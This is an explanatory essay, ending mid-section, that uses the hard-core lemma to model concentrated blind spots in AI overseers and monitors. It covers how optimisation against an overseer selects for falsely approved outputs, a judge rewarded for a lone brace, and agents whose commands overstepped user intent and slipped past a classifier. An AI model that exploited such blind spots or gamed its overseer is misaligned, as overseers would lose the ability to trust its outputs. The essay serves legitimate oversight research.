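# Hard-core sets as a model for concentrated blind spots in an AI overseer

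## What an overseer is and what its failure rate measures

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person, model or procedure that approves or rejects an AI system's outputs. Examples include a programmer who reads an assistant's code before merging it, a suite of tests, and a second language model that approves or blocks an agent's commands. The system whose outputs need approval is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks the next action.

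People usually describe an overseer's accuracy with an average, such as "right 99% of the time." An overseer with that average might have about a 1% chance of error on every output, or it might be almost perfect on 98% of outputs and no better than a coin flip on the remaining 2%. The difference hardly matters for outputs that turn up at random, but it matters a lot once developers train a policy to win the overseer's approval, because the training rewards any output the overseer approves, including those it approves by mistake.

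The hard-core lemma, a theorem in complexity theory, gives conditions under which every overseer with a given amount of compute must do barely better than guessing on the same set of inputs, called a hard-core set. How much this should worry anyone who relies on an overseer depends on whether the overseer's errors can concentrate on one set of inputs, whether a policy can find those inputs, and whether asking the overseer again helps.

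### A verdict as a guess at a yes/no truth

The overseer is usually weaker than the policy it checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell how the code will run by reading it.

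Let x be the task together with the policy's output, and let f(x) be 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The overseer looks at x and returns a verdict h(x), also 1 or 0, as its guess at f(x). It fails on x whenever h(x) ≠ f(x).

This assumes that there is a truth to guess, which is clear enough for a sum but much less so for an essay. Even in mathematics, someone has to choose f. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a bad output if the standard is valid reasoning.

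An overseer can fail in either direction. A false approval is a bad output that it accepts; a false rejection is a good output that it refuses. (The literature mostly says "false positive" and "false negative", and readers should check which is which. For Gupta and Joshi a false positive is a false approval. For a classifier that looks for danger it is a false rejection.)

The failure rate is the share of inputs on which the verdict is wrong, and a share needs a population. That population is the reference distribution, D:

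failure rate = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The last component is the budget, the amount of computation an overseer may use to reach a verdict. For a person, the budget is time and attention. An overseer with no limit could redo the policy's work from scratch and compare the results.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an overseer with two stages that use different amounts of computation. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a language model replaces the human who would otherwise approve its commands. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token. The second reasons at length, and runs only on actions the first stage flagged. Alone, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With the second stage added, false rejections fell to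 0.4% and false approvals rose to 17%, about nine of the 52. More computation made the overseer more lenient here because the second stage sees only actions the first one blocked, so the only change it can make is to allow them.

People do worse on some tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their approval prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but the decline within a session suggests that a human overseer's budget shrinks with use.

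### What a 1% failure rate leaves open

Suppose an overseer with a 1% failure rate reviews one million outputs from D. It returns about 10,000 wrong verdicts, but the failure rate doesn't determine which outputs receive them. If the errors are spread evenly, any 20,000 outputs contain about 200 of them. If the overseer flips a coin on one group of 20,000 and is right about everything else, that group contains all 10,000. In either case, an auditor who rechecks 1,000 random verdicts finds around ten mistakes and has little reason to suspect that they are connected.

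The number doesn't fix the direction of the errors either. Say that 2% of the million outputs are bad. The 10,000 mistakes could all be false rejections, and then the overseer has caught every bad output. They could all be false approvals, and then it has passed half of them. If only 1% of the outputs are bad, an overseer that approves everything unread has a failure rate of exactly 1%. In general, with a share b of bad outputs,

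failure rate = b × (share of bad outputs approved) + (1 − b) × (share of good outputs rejected),

and when b is small the first term nearly vanishes, however large the share inside it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the rate at which a verifier accepts a worker's actual errors separately, for just this reason. Anthropic's classifier shows the size of the effect. Nobody has published how many of an agent's real actions are dangerous, but if it were one in a thousand, the figures above would give a failure rate of about 0.42%, and one dangerous action in six would still go through.

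When researchers break down a real overseer's average error rate, they often find the errors concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models pick the better of two answers. On a hard subset, the best judge was right 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% of the time when the worse answer's fault was an omission, where chance was 50%. The subset included only items that at least one judge got wrong, which probably exaggerates the gap. But on a second hard set, which Li and colleagues built without reference to the judges' errors, the two judges best at catching omissions were among the three least accurate overall.

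The clumps can also overlap from one overseer to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. This is suggestive but far from establishing a hard-core set, because a ninth judge may not share the weakness, and the lemma concerns every possible overseer within a budget.

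The failure rate also depends on the choice of D, the distribution of questions. The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. It considers the assumption that the judge errs on at most a small fraction of questions, in unknown places. The post distinguishes the questions people ordinarily meet from those that trained debaters steer towards, which form a different distribution. Most of the debaters' questions could lie inside the small fraction where the judge is wrong, and a low failure rate on ordinary questions would then give no safety.

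Language-model judges have already shown a gap of this sort. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested six judges of mathematics answers on a policy's own work and found balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on right and on wrong answers) between 0.93 and 0.99. One judge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979, accepted a lone opening brace as a correct solution to 63% of the problems. The accuracy test could hardly have revealed this, because before any special training the policy produced a brace or a similarly empty answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Accepting all 19 would have raised a judge's failure rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

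### Two ways to optimize for approval

A policy's outputs can move away from D because somebody uses the overseer's verdicts to select among them or to train the policy. The simpler method is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the policy, has the overseer score each, and keeps the one with the best score. This changes which outputs people see but leaves the policy itself unchanged.

That is already enough to make false approvals common. Iyengar derives the chance that the chosen output is correct when the overseer says only yes or no and the system submits a random approved candidate. Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that are correct, τ the share of correct outputs that the overseer approves, and φ the share of wrong ones that it approves. As n grows, the chance of submitting a correct output rises towards

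τp / (τp + φ(1 − p))

and never passes it. This treats the candidates as independent draws for a given task. Take an overseer that errs on 1% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, so that its failure rate is 1% whatever it reviews. On a task that the policy gets right half the time, the ceiling is 99%. On a task where it is right once in a hundred tries, the ceiling is 50%. Half of what the system hands over is wrong, with errors spread perfectly evenly, simply because bad candidates so outnumber good ones. Extra samples don't help. Concentrated errors would come on top of this.

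The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. In the version that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the overseer scores each 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. The next round samples from the adjusted policy, so a habit that is rare at the start can become common if the overseer keeps approving it. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems at every step, which came to 76,800 judged answers over 300 steps.

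Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method has moved a policy from its starting point. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier an output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy keeps only half of its old outputs, in their old proportions, each becomes twice as likely and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it keeps only one output in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

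The standard formula for how far best-of-n moves a policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it to put n = 1,000 at about 6 nats and n = 60,000 at about 10. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and the paper's counterexample is a yes/no overseer. If a policy has two equally likely outputs and the overseer approves one, best-of-n never moves the policy more than 0.69 nats, however large n is. The same reasoning applies at any approval rate, because selecting on a yes or no can discard the outputs the overseer rejects but can't rank the ones it accepts.

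Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point, so developers often subtract a constant β times the KL divergence from the reward. Beirami and colleagues give the policy that maximizes the difference. It multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If approval is worth 1 and rejection 0, every approved output gains the same factor over every rejected one. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, whether or not the approval was correct. The divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though, because in experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n for similar gains.

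*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimization leaves their mistakes concentrated among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Why anyone uses a weak overseer

For many tasks, no better overseer is available. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but no single person can judge the design of a transit system or the management of a large computer network well enough to train a policy on those judgments. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and proposes building an overseer for them out of weaker parts.

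Iterated amplification starts with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert receives a question, picks out a subquestion, and passes it to a copy of the model. After several subquestions, the expert combines the replies into an answer. Training then teaches the model to give that answer directly. The improved model assists the expert in the next round, where the expert can manage slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the expert would have said.

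Errors can spread through this process in two ways. A model that learns to imitate the combined system also learns its mistakes, and combining answers creates more chances for error. If an answer needs ten subanswers, each independently wrong 1% of the time, at least one is wrong in 9.6% of cases. Christiano distinguishes two remedies, reliability amplification for making a system that usually works fail less often, and security amplification for making the inputs that break it harder to find.

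The 2018 experiments don't show how serious the problem is, since they used five toy tasks and a hand-coded algorithm in place of the expert. The 9.6% figure also depends on errors being spread evenly across questions. If they are concentrated in one region, a line of subquestions that stays outside it may contain no errors, while one that enters it gets answers no better than coin flips at every step inside.

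## The hard-core lemma: why mild difficulty collects in one set of inputs

Every imperfect overseer has a region where it does no better than a coin flip, if the region can be chosen after its errors are known. The earlier overseer gave 10,000 wrong verdicts in a million. If we combine those outputs with any 10,000 that it judged correctly, it is right on exactly half of the combined set, however its errors are spread. More generally, an overseer with failure rate δ always has a set of density 2δ, meaning a 2δ share of D, on which it is right half the time.

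Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, starts from this construction. By itself it is no cause for worry, because the pile holds one overseer's mistakes and a second overseer might get all of them right. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem*, point out that two overseers that each err on 1% of inputs can err on a different 1%. The hard-core lemma concerns a single pile that is hard for every overseer within a budget. Each overseer trivially has its own bad set, but it is surprising that one set should be bad for all of them. The complexity theorist Luca Trevisan has called the lemma "one of the bits of magic of complexity theory."

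### Three overseers and a hundred inputs

A small example shows what could prevent such a set from existing. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs and three overseers, A, B and C, each wrong on two of them. Then δ is 2%, and a set of density 2δ contains four inputs.

Suppose first that the overseers' errors don't overlap, so that A errs on inputs 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, and C on 5 and 6. On any four inputs, at least one overseer gets three or more right. For all three to be right on only half, each would have to make two errors, for a total of six, but four inputs contain at most four errors because no two overseers err on the same input. The majority verdict is always right, because at least two of the three overseers are right on every input.

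Now suppose all three overseers err on inputs 1 and 2. Each is then right on exactly half of the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, and their majority vote makes the same two errors. This example is a little artificial, though, because when verdicts are yes or no, overseers that err on exactly the same inputs give the same verdict on every input, so the three are really one overseer.

Suppose instead that the errors partly overlap, with A wrong on inputs 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3. Each overseer again gets two out of four right on the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. The majority is wrong on inputs 1, 2 and 3, so the committee fails on 3% of inputs, which is worse than any of its members. But the overseers disagree only on those three inputs, and the one in the minority is always right, so a committee that sides with the minority whenever they disagree would make no errors. A set can therefore be hard for each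 of several overseers but easy for a simple combination of them, which is why the lemma needs two budgets, a larger one for the assumption and a smaller one for the conclusion.

### What the lemma states

Complexity theorists measure an overseer's budget by circuit size. A circuit is a network of elementary yes/no operations, called gates, that takes n bits in and puts one bit out, and its size is the number of gates. As before, f(x) is the true answer for input x. Suppose that every circuit C of size at most s satisfies

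Pr[C(x) ≠ f(x)] ≥ δ, with x drawn from D.

Then there is a set H, of density about 2δ, such that every circuit C of size at most s′ satisfies

Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1/2 + γ, with x drawn from H,

where s′ is roughly γ²s, up to logarithmic factors.

The number δ is now the hardness of the problem f, which means that every overseer within the budget s has a failure rate of at least δ. The advantage γ is the most by which the accuracy of an overseer within the budget s′ can exceed one half on H. Anyone applying the lemma can choose γ freely, but a smaller γ makes s′ smaller. The hard-core set H depends on f and on these numbers, but not on C. "Every circuit" includes circuits that nobody has built or would know how to find.

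Suppose δ is 1% and γ is 5%. If every overseer within budget s errs on at least 1% of inputs, then there is a set H of 2% of inputs on which every overseer within budget s′ is right at most 55% of the time. The lemma shows that H exists but doesn't identify the inputs in it, and it doesn't limit how well or badly an overseer does on other inputs.

The original lemma assumed that D was uniform, with all n-bit inputs equally likely. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) gives a version for any distribution and any class of functions, in which at least one of two cases must hold. In the easy case, f can be computed correctly on all but a δ share of inputs by averaging a limited number of functions from the class and comparing the average with a threshold. In the hard case, there is a hard-core region of density 2δ. The three toy overseers fit this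 pattern. A vote corrects every error when their errors are disjoint, but when they share errors, there are four inputs on which no overseer gets more than half right.

### Why the density is 2δ

If an overseer is wrong half the time on a set of density 2δ, its errors on that set alone make up a δ share of all inputs, as Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan note in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2024). A hard-core set of this size is therefore just big enough to account for all the hardness that the lemma assumes.

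In general, no larger set can exist. Suppose some overseer within the smaller budget has a failure rate of exactly δ, which the assumption allows. It errs on at least a 1/2 − γ share of H, so if H has density ρ, it errs on at least a ρ(1/2 − γ) share of all inputs. That share cannot exceed δ, so ρ ≤ δ/(1/2 − γ). With δ at 1% and γ at 5%, H can take up at most 2.2% of inputs, and this bound approaches 2% as γ approaches 0.

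The same arithmetic shows where such an overseer's errors must be. On an H of density 2%, it errs at least 45% of the time, which accounts for 0.9 of its one percentage point of total error. That leaves at most 0.1 point for the other 98% of inputs, or about one error per thousand of them. An overseer that only just meets the floor must therefore be nearly perfect outside H. If it failed on 5% of inputs instead, most of its errors could be anywhere.

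### The proof: reweight, then vote

The usual proof works by contraposition. It assumes that no hard-core set exists, so that for every dense set of inputs some overseer within the budget s′ is right more than 1/2 + γ of the time. It then combines these overseers into one of size at most s that errs on less than a δ fraction of inputs, which contradicts the assumption that f has hardness δ for size s.

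In 1999, Klivans and Servedio recognized in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that this construction is a case of boosting, a machine-learning technique for combining many barely useful predictors into one good one. *Lecture 21* (Rubinfeld and Forbes, 2012) proves the lemma with density δ using little beyond counting. Doubling the density to 2δ takes a further idea.

Every input starts with weight 1. Each round adds to a committee an overseer within the budget s′ that has an edge of γ when inputs are sampled in proportion to their weights. By assumption, such an overseer exists as long as the average weight is at least δ. The weights are then reset according to each input's margin, which is the number of committee members who are right about it minus the number who are wrong. An input with a zero or negative margin gets weight 1. As the margin rises above zero, the weight falls linearly, reaching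 0 at a fixed cutoff. Later rounds thus concentrate on inputs where the margin is negative or small. Developers do something similar when they retrain an overseer on its own failures.

The procedure stops as soon as the average weight drops below δ. At that point, every input on which the committee's majority vote is wrong has weight exactly 1. If those inputs made up a δ share or more of all inputs, the average weight would be at least δ, so the majority vote must err on less than a δ share.

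It remains to show that the process stops. Because the new overseer in each round has an edge of γ, the weight of the inputs it gets right exceeds the weight of those it gets wrong by at least 2γ times the total weight, and so by at least 2γδ times the number of inputs. These gains can't continue forever, because no single input can keep contributing. Once the committee is right about an input by a large enough margin, the input's weight is zero. If the margin goes up and down, the loss from each wrong verdict nearly cancels the gain from the right verdict it undoes. Rubinfeld and Forbes call this the "elevator argument", since a lift that keeps going from floor 3 to floor 4 must keep coming back down in between. Comparing the guaranteed gain per round with the most that each input can contribute shows that the process takes at most 1/(2γ²δ²) rounds, which is two million for δ = 1% and γ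 = 5%.

A better reweighting rule needs far fewer overseers. Barak, Hardt and Kale, in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, multiply each weight by a factor after every round. If the average weight falls below δ, they scale all the weights up by a common factor, capping each at 1, until the average is back at δ. A plain majority vote of about log(1/δ)/γ² overseers is then enough. In the example, this is a few thousand, up to a constant factor.

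### Why the vote costs a factor of 1/γ²

The committee is itself an overseer, so the contradiction arises only if its total size is at most s, the size up to which f is hard. A committee of q members, each of size s′, has total size about qs′, plus a little for counting votes. So s′ can be at most about s/q, and the lemma guarantees hardness on the hard-core set only against overseers smaller than s by about a factor of q.

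The value of q is around 1/γ² for the same reason that it takes many tosses to spot a slightly biased coin. If committee members were each right 55% of the time, independently, on every input, a majority vote of about 540 of them would get the error down to 1%. If they were right only 52.5% of the time, it would take about 2,150, so halving the edge over chance quadruples the committee size needed. Real overseers don't err independently, and reweighting helps find members that err on different inputs.

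Klivans and Servedio cite a result by Yoav Freund that any boosting algorithm must combine at least on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² weak predictors to bring the error below δ.

The larger budget must also be able to compute a majority vote, and some very restricted kinds of computation can't count well enough to do so. Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011), in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, examined one such class, circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can also count modulo a prime number. They proved that a broad family of proofs, including all the known ones, cannot establish the lemma for this class, because any such proof would yield a circuit in the class that approximates the majority function.

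### From weights to a set

The boosting argument works with weights, so it directly produces a hard-core measure. A measure assigns each input a weight between 0 and 1, and its density is the average weight. A set is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Fractional weights allow finer adjustments. For example, if an overseer is wrong on one input and right on two others, giving the error weight 1 and the other two weight 1/2 each makes the overseer's weighted accuracy exactly one half.

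The density requirement stops a measure from putting all its weight on a few unusual inputs. Under a uniform D, a measure of density δ can make an input at most 1/δ times as likely as it was, so at a density of 2%, no input becomes more than fifty times as likely. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) uses this property to connect hard-core measures with boosting algorithms.

We can turn a measure into a set by including each input at random, with probability equal to its weight. For any one overseer, accuracy on the random set will almost certainly be close to accuracy under the measure, because the randomness averages out over a huge number of inputs. The same set must work against all small overseers, but there are fewer than 2^(ns′) circuits of size s′, and the chance of a bad mismatch for any one of them shrinks exponentially in 2^n, the number of inputs. As long as s′ is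 well below 2^n, some set works for all of them. The conversion weakens the guarantee slightly. Klivans and Servedio quote it as turning an advantage of γ under the measure into 2γ on the set. It also needs an enormous number of possible inputs, so it could fail with only a hundred.

### Who proved what, and how the set doubled in size

Russell Impagliazzo proved the lemma in 1995, with a hard-core set of density δ. He wanted a new proof of Yao's XOR lemma, a result about combining many questions into one. His paper included a second proof, by Noam Nisan, which treats the problem as a game. Klivans and Servedio credit Robert Schapire, who founded the theory of boosting in 1990, with first noticing that a boosting algorithm implies the existence of a hard-core distribution. They matched boosting to the hard-core set construction step by step, then used better boosting algorithms to reduce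 the loss of budget.

Impagliazzo asked whether the set could be twice as large. Thomas Holenstein showed that it could in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement*, published in 2005 and first circulated as Holenstein (2004). (Holenstein writes the hardness as δ/2, so the set in that paper has density δ.) The proof extends Nisan's game. One player picks an overseer, the other picks a set of density 2δ, and the first player's payoff is the overseer's accuracy on the set. Suppose that for every set, and every lottery over sets, some overseer has an edge. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, a single lottery over overseers then has an edge on every set. A committee drawn from that lottery, with a number of members proportional to n/γ², also has an edge on every set.

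The doubling comes from how this committee reaches its verdict. A simple majority vote guarantees only that the errors cover a smaller share of inputs than the dense sets do. Holenstein instead lets S be the 2δ share of inputs on which the committee does worst, and sets a threshold at the largest margin by which it is right anywhere in S. The verdict follows the majority when the committee's margin reaches the threshold, and is otherwise a coin flip biased towards the majority in proportion to the margin. Outside S the committee is right by at least the threshold, so the verdict is always correct. Inside S the verdict is correct more than half the time on average, so the overall error rate is less than half of 2δ, which is δ. Fixing the random flips to whichever outcomes give the fewest errors then turns the result into an ordinary circuit.

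This version has a larger set but loses a factor of n in the budget, because the committee has to represent the lottery faithfully on all 2^n inputs. With Holenstein's explicit constants, for inputs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of plain text) and γ = 5%, the set is hard only for overseers about 3.2 million times smaller than those in the assumption. The statement by Gopalan and colleagues combines density 2δ with the shorter vote, but for a measure instead of a set. The main versions compare as follows, with constant factors left out.

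| Version | Density of the hard-core region | Smaller budget s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo | δ | γ²δ²s |
| Nisan, in Impagliazzo's paper | δ | γ²s / log(1/(γδ)) |
| Klivans and Servedio, as improved in 2003 | δ/2 | γ²s / log(1/δ) |
| Holenstein | 2δ | γ²s / n |
| Barak and colleagues | δ | γ²s / log(1/δ) |
| Gopalan and colleagues | 2δ | γ²s / log(1/δ) |

### Whether the budget has to shrink

The factor of γ² in every row could reflect a fact about hard problems or just the kind of proof everyone has used, and for a long time nobody knew which. In 2011 Lu and colleagues proved that the loss is unavoidable for any proof that uses the overseers as black boxes, queries a limited number of them about x, and combines their answers. They took a random f and a large collection of overseers, each an independent noisy copy of f that is right slightly more than half the time. There are so many copies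 that no dense set defeats them all, but a procedure that queries fewer than about log(1/δ)/γ² of them can't reliably recover f. The result left open whether a different kind of proof could do better. Settling that seemed to require proving that particular functions need large circuits, which is notoriously difficult.

Blanc and colleagues got around the obstacle in 2024 with a counting argument that shows a suitable function exists without constructing one. Their starting point can be pictured as a checklist of 10,000 items, each equally likely to pass or fail, where an output is acceptable if more than half the items pass. An overseer that reads only 5,000 items errs on more than a fifth of outputs, so the task is hard at that budget. But reading even one item gives a small edge. The winning side typically leads by about 80 items, say 5,040 to 4,960, so an item picked at random agrees with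 the overall result about 50.4% of the time. Restricting attention to a dense set can't remove this edge, because close results are too rare to fill one. In general, an overseer that reads one of k items keeps an edge on the order of 1/√k on every dense set. If γ is that small, γ²k is about one item, so the drop from k/2 items to one is as steep as the lemma allows.

To carry this over to circuits, Blanc and colleagues replace each item with a separate question that is itself expensive to answer, so that the number of items read becomes circuit size. The hard part of the proof is ruling out overseers that half-answer many questions instead of fully answering a few. The result is a function on which every circuit of size s errs at least 1% of the time, although on every set of constant density some circuit of size about γ²s has an edge of γ. ("Constant" here means that the density stays fixed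 while the other quantities vary.)

Kumar found a much shorter proof in 2025, which covers more combinations of budget and advantage. The function is a lookup table that depends only on the first k bits of the input, with each of its 2^k entries set by a coin toss. There are far more such tables than small circuits, so for any fixed δ below 0.49, there is a table on which every circuit up to a size of about 2^k/k errs on at least a δ share of inputs. A small advantage over guessing requires only a much smaller table, which can be made by splitting the full one into blocks of 64 entries and storing only the more common answer in each block. Random blocks are seldom evenly split, and the more common answer covers about 35 of the 64 entries on average, so the smaller table is right about 55% of the time at roughly a sixty-fourth of the size. Since the advantage shrinks with the square root of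 the block length, an advantage of γ requires about a γ² fraction of the full table.

That argument covers inputs drawn uniformly. Kumar extends it to any distribution by mixing in pseudorandom bits. For any proposed set H, dense or not, some circuit of size about γ²s then has an edge of γ on H, so the function has no hard-core set for circuits of that size.

So the factor of γ² is unavoidable for some problems, but the functions that prove this are artificial. Kumar's is a table of coin tosses, and the one by Blanc and colleagues combines many arbitrary functions. For a more natural task, the hard-core set might still defeat overseers with nearly the whole budget s, and neither result gives a way to check. Both results also concern fixed values of δ. According to Kumar, it is still open whether the remaining factor of log(1/δ) is necessary.

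## Applying the lemma to an overseer, and the assumptions this takes

The terms of the hard-core lemma map almost one to one onto oversight, although the lemma is not about AI or approval. Circuits correspond to overseers, and circuit size corresponds to an overseer's budget. The table lists the other correspondences and how someone could learn each quantity.

| In the lemma | In oversight | How anyone could learn it |
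|---|---|---|
| f(x) | Whether output x is acceptable | Fix a standard, then check x with far more time than the overseer has |
| D | The outputs on which people measure the failure rate | Keep logs of ordinary use |
| s | A budget within which every overseer and every committee errs on at least a δ share of D | Assume it |
| δ | The floor under all those failure rates | Assume it; tests can only show that it is no higher than some value |
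| γ | The largest edge over a coin flip that still counts as guessing | Choose it |
| s′ | The smaller budget of the overseers that H defeats | Calculate it from s, γ and δ |
| H | A set of outputs, of density about 2δ, that defeats all of them | The lemma gives no method |

### A floor under every overseer, committees included

δ has to hold for all overseers, so it can't be set from the measured failure rate of just one.

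The measurement gives an upper bound on δ, but the lemma needs a lower bound. If one overseer within the budget errs on 1% of outputs, then the best overseer within the budget errs on 1% or less, so δ is at most 1%. It could be 0.3%, or zero if another overseer within the budget gets everything right, in which case the lemma yields nothing. A small failure rate is therefore compatible with a hard-core set but is no evidence that one exists. Testing more overseers can lower the upper bound but can't prove a lower bound. If someone tested a thousand very different overseers and none got below 1%, a lower bound near 1% would start to look plausible, but the next overseer could still err less often.

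Even the ceiling depends on knowing the right answers. Under the UK AISI post on systematic human error, a commenter asked how anyone could measure a judge's error rate on questions that have no answer key. One reply suggested giving such questions to teams of experts with more time and money. That could work for oversight too, but the experts would need a budget well above s, because if they could settle every case within s, they would be an overseer with an error rate below the floor.

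The proof builds a committee of about log(1/δ)/γ² members, so the floor on the failure rate must hold for committees of that size. When δ is 1% and γ is 5%, that is about 1,800 members, ignoring constant factors. If the overseer is a person who reads each output for one minute, we have to assume that no team could get below a 1% failure rate with 1,800 reader-minutes per output, or about 30 hours. Only then can we conclude that there is a set of outputs on which every one-minute reader does little better than guessing. The assumption is fairly easy to believe when the output is a plan for a transit system, but hard to believe for a ten-line code change.

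If we accept a weaker conclusion, we can make a weaker assumption. With γ at 25%, the committee shrinks to about 74 members, and the floor only has to hold for an hour and a quarter of reading. One-minute readers may then be right on up to 75% of H, which is still a serious blind spot in an overseer that people describe as 99% accurate.

Casacuberta and colleagues state the same requirement for an arbitrary class of overseers. For a hard-core set to defeat the whole class, the floor must hold for every procedure that consults members of the class a limited number of times and does some computation with their answers. Such a procedure might take a vote, send code to one judge and prose to another, or side with the minority as in the earlier toy example. A developer who has compared five judges and kept the best has tested very few of these procedures.

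### An overseer that errs on 1.2% of outputs

Suppose the floor δ really is 1%, with γ at 5% and H at 2% of D as before. An overseer within the smaller budget s′ that has a failure rate of 1.2% still errs on at least 45% of H, which contributes at least 0.9 percentage points to that rate. The other 98% of outputs contribute at most 0.3 points, so its error rate on them is at most about 0.3%.

In a batch of one million outputs, H contains 20,000, and the overseer returns 12,000 wrong verdicts, at least 9,000 of them in H. At most 11,000 can be in H. If the overseer erred on more than 55% of H, reversing all its verdicts would give an overseer that is right on more than 55% of H, which the lemma rules out. (Reversal takes one extra gate, so this assumes that the budget has a gate to spare.) The remaining 1,000 to 3,000 errors are scattered over the other 980,000 outputs.

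The errors concentrate like this only because the overseer is nearly as good as any overseer could be. In general, if its failure rate is e, the share of its errors that must lie in H is at least

δ(1 − 2γ) / e,

which is 75% here. If the true floor were 0.2%, H would have density 0.4% and would have to contain only 15% of the same overseer's errors. The rest could be ordinary mistakes, and a better overseer might avoid them. Nobody who knows only the 1.2% can tell these two situations apart.

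The calculation also fails for an overseer that uses the full budget s. It still errs on at least 1% of outputs, but it may do much better than 55% on H. Blanc and colleagues proved that for some problems the drop from s to s′ cannot be avoided, so a larger budget can improve an overseer's accuracy on H even when its overall error rate must stay at or above 1%.

### What an approval is worth inside H

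The lemma limits how often an overseer is right on H. Someone who relies on the overseer wants to know how likely an approved output is to be good, which is slightly different.

An overseer that approves everything and one that rejects everything both need almost no computation. They fit within any budget, so each is right on at most 55% of H. The first is right about exactly the good outputs and the second about exactly the bad ones, so between 45% and 55% of H is good, even if 98% of the outputs in D are good.

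Now take an overseer that approves half of H. Let b be the share of H that is bad, and w the share that is bad and that the overseer approves anyway. The overseer is right about the good outputs it approves, which are a share 1/2 − w of H, and about the bad outputs it rejects, a share b − w. Adding these gives

accuracy on H = 1/2 + b − 2w.

The accuracy is between 45% and 55% because of the reversal argument, and b is in the same range. Therefore, w is between 20% and 30% of H. Since the overseer approves 50% of H, between 40% and 60% of those approvals are wrong.

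An approval carries even less information than that range suggests, because much of the range comes from uncertainty about b. The share of approvals that are wrong is 2w, which equals b plus one half minus the accuracy. The accuracy differs from one half by at most five percentage points, so if someone knows that an output lies in H, learning that the overseer approved it should change their estimate of the chance that it is good by at most five points.

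If the overseer approves some other share a of H, the same algebra shows that the share of its approvals that are wrong lies within γ/a of one half. At a = 10% this range runs from zero to 100%, so the lemma allows an overseer that approves only a tenth of H and is right every time it approves. Such an overseer would not be very useful on H, because it would reject more than four fifths of the good outputs there.

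In the batch of one million, an overseer that approves half of H lets through between 4,000 and 6,000 bad outputs from H. It also approves several hundred thousand outputs from outside H, nearly all correctly, and its verdicts don't distinguish the two groups.

### When the truth isn't yes or no

Defining a yes/no f for essays requires a fixed standard, such as whether most of a panel of ten experts would accept the essay. Each standard gives a different f, with its own floor and hard-core set, so an overseer could have a blind spot when judging whether essays are persuasive to experts but not when judging whether they are free of factual errors.

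The mathematics also works when the right verdict is partly random. Casacuberta and colleagues define hardness for randomized functions, so the right verdict on x could be whatever a randomly chosen expert would say. But then some of the floor may be disagreement among experts. Suppose experts split evenly on 2% of outputs and agree on the rest. If we score verdicts against a random expert, every overseer errs on at least 1% of outputs, no matter how much computation it uses, and the contested outputs form a perfect hard-core set. Yet the overseer hasn't missed anything there, because the experts don't agree on what it should have seen. Before treating a floor as a safety problem, we have to check that a better-informed judge would catch the errors.

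Salil Vadhan and Jia Zheng give a weaker analogue for truths with more than two values, such as grades. If every overseer within the larger budget gets the grade wrong at least a δ share of the time, then weaker overseers can't tell the real grades from a partly random substitute that even a guesser with no budget limit would get wrong about that often. This makes the grades look unpredictable but doesn't concentrate the unpredictability in one set, and the loss of budget grows with the number of possible grades.

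### People are not circuits

A reviewer who gets tired, remembers yesterday's cases and phones a colleague is not a network of logic gates, but the proof hardly relies on gates. It requires only a way to combine overseers and a way to measure the resources the combination uses.

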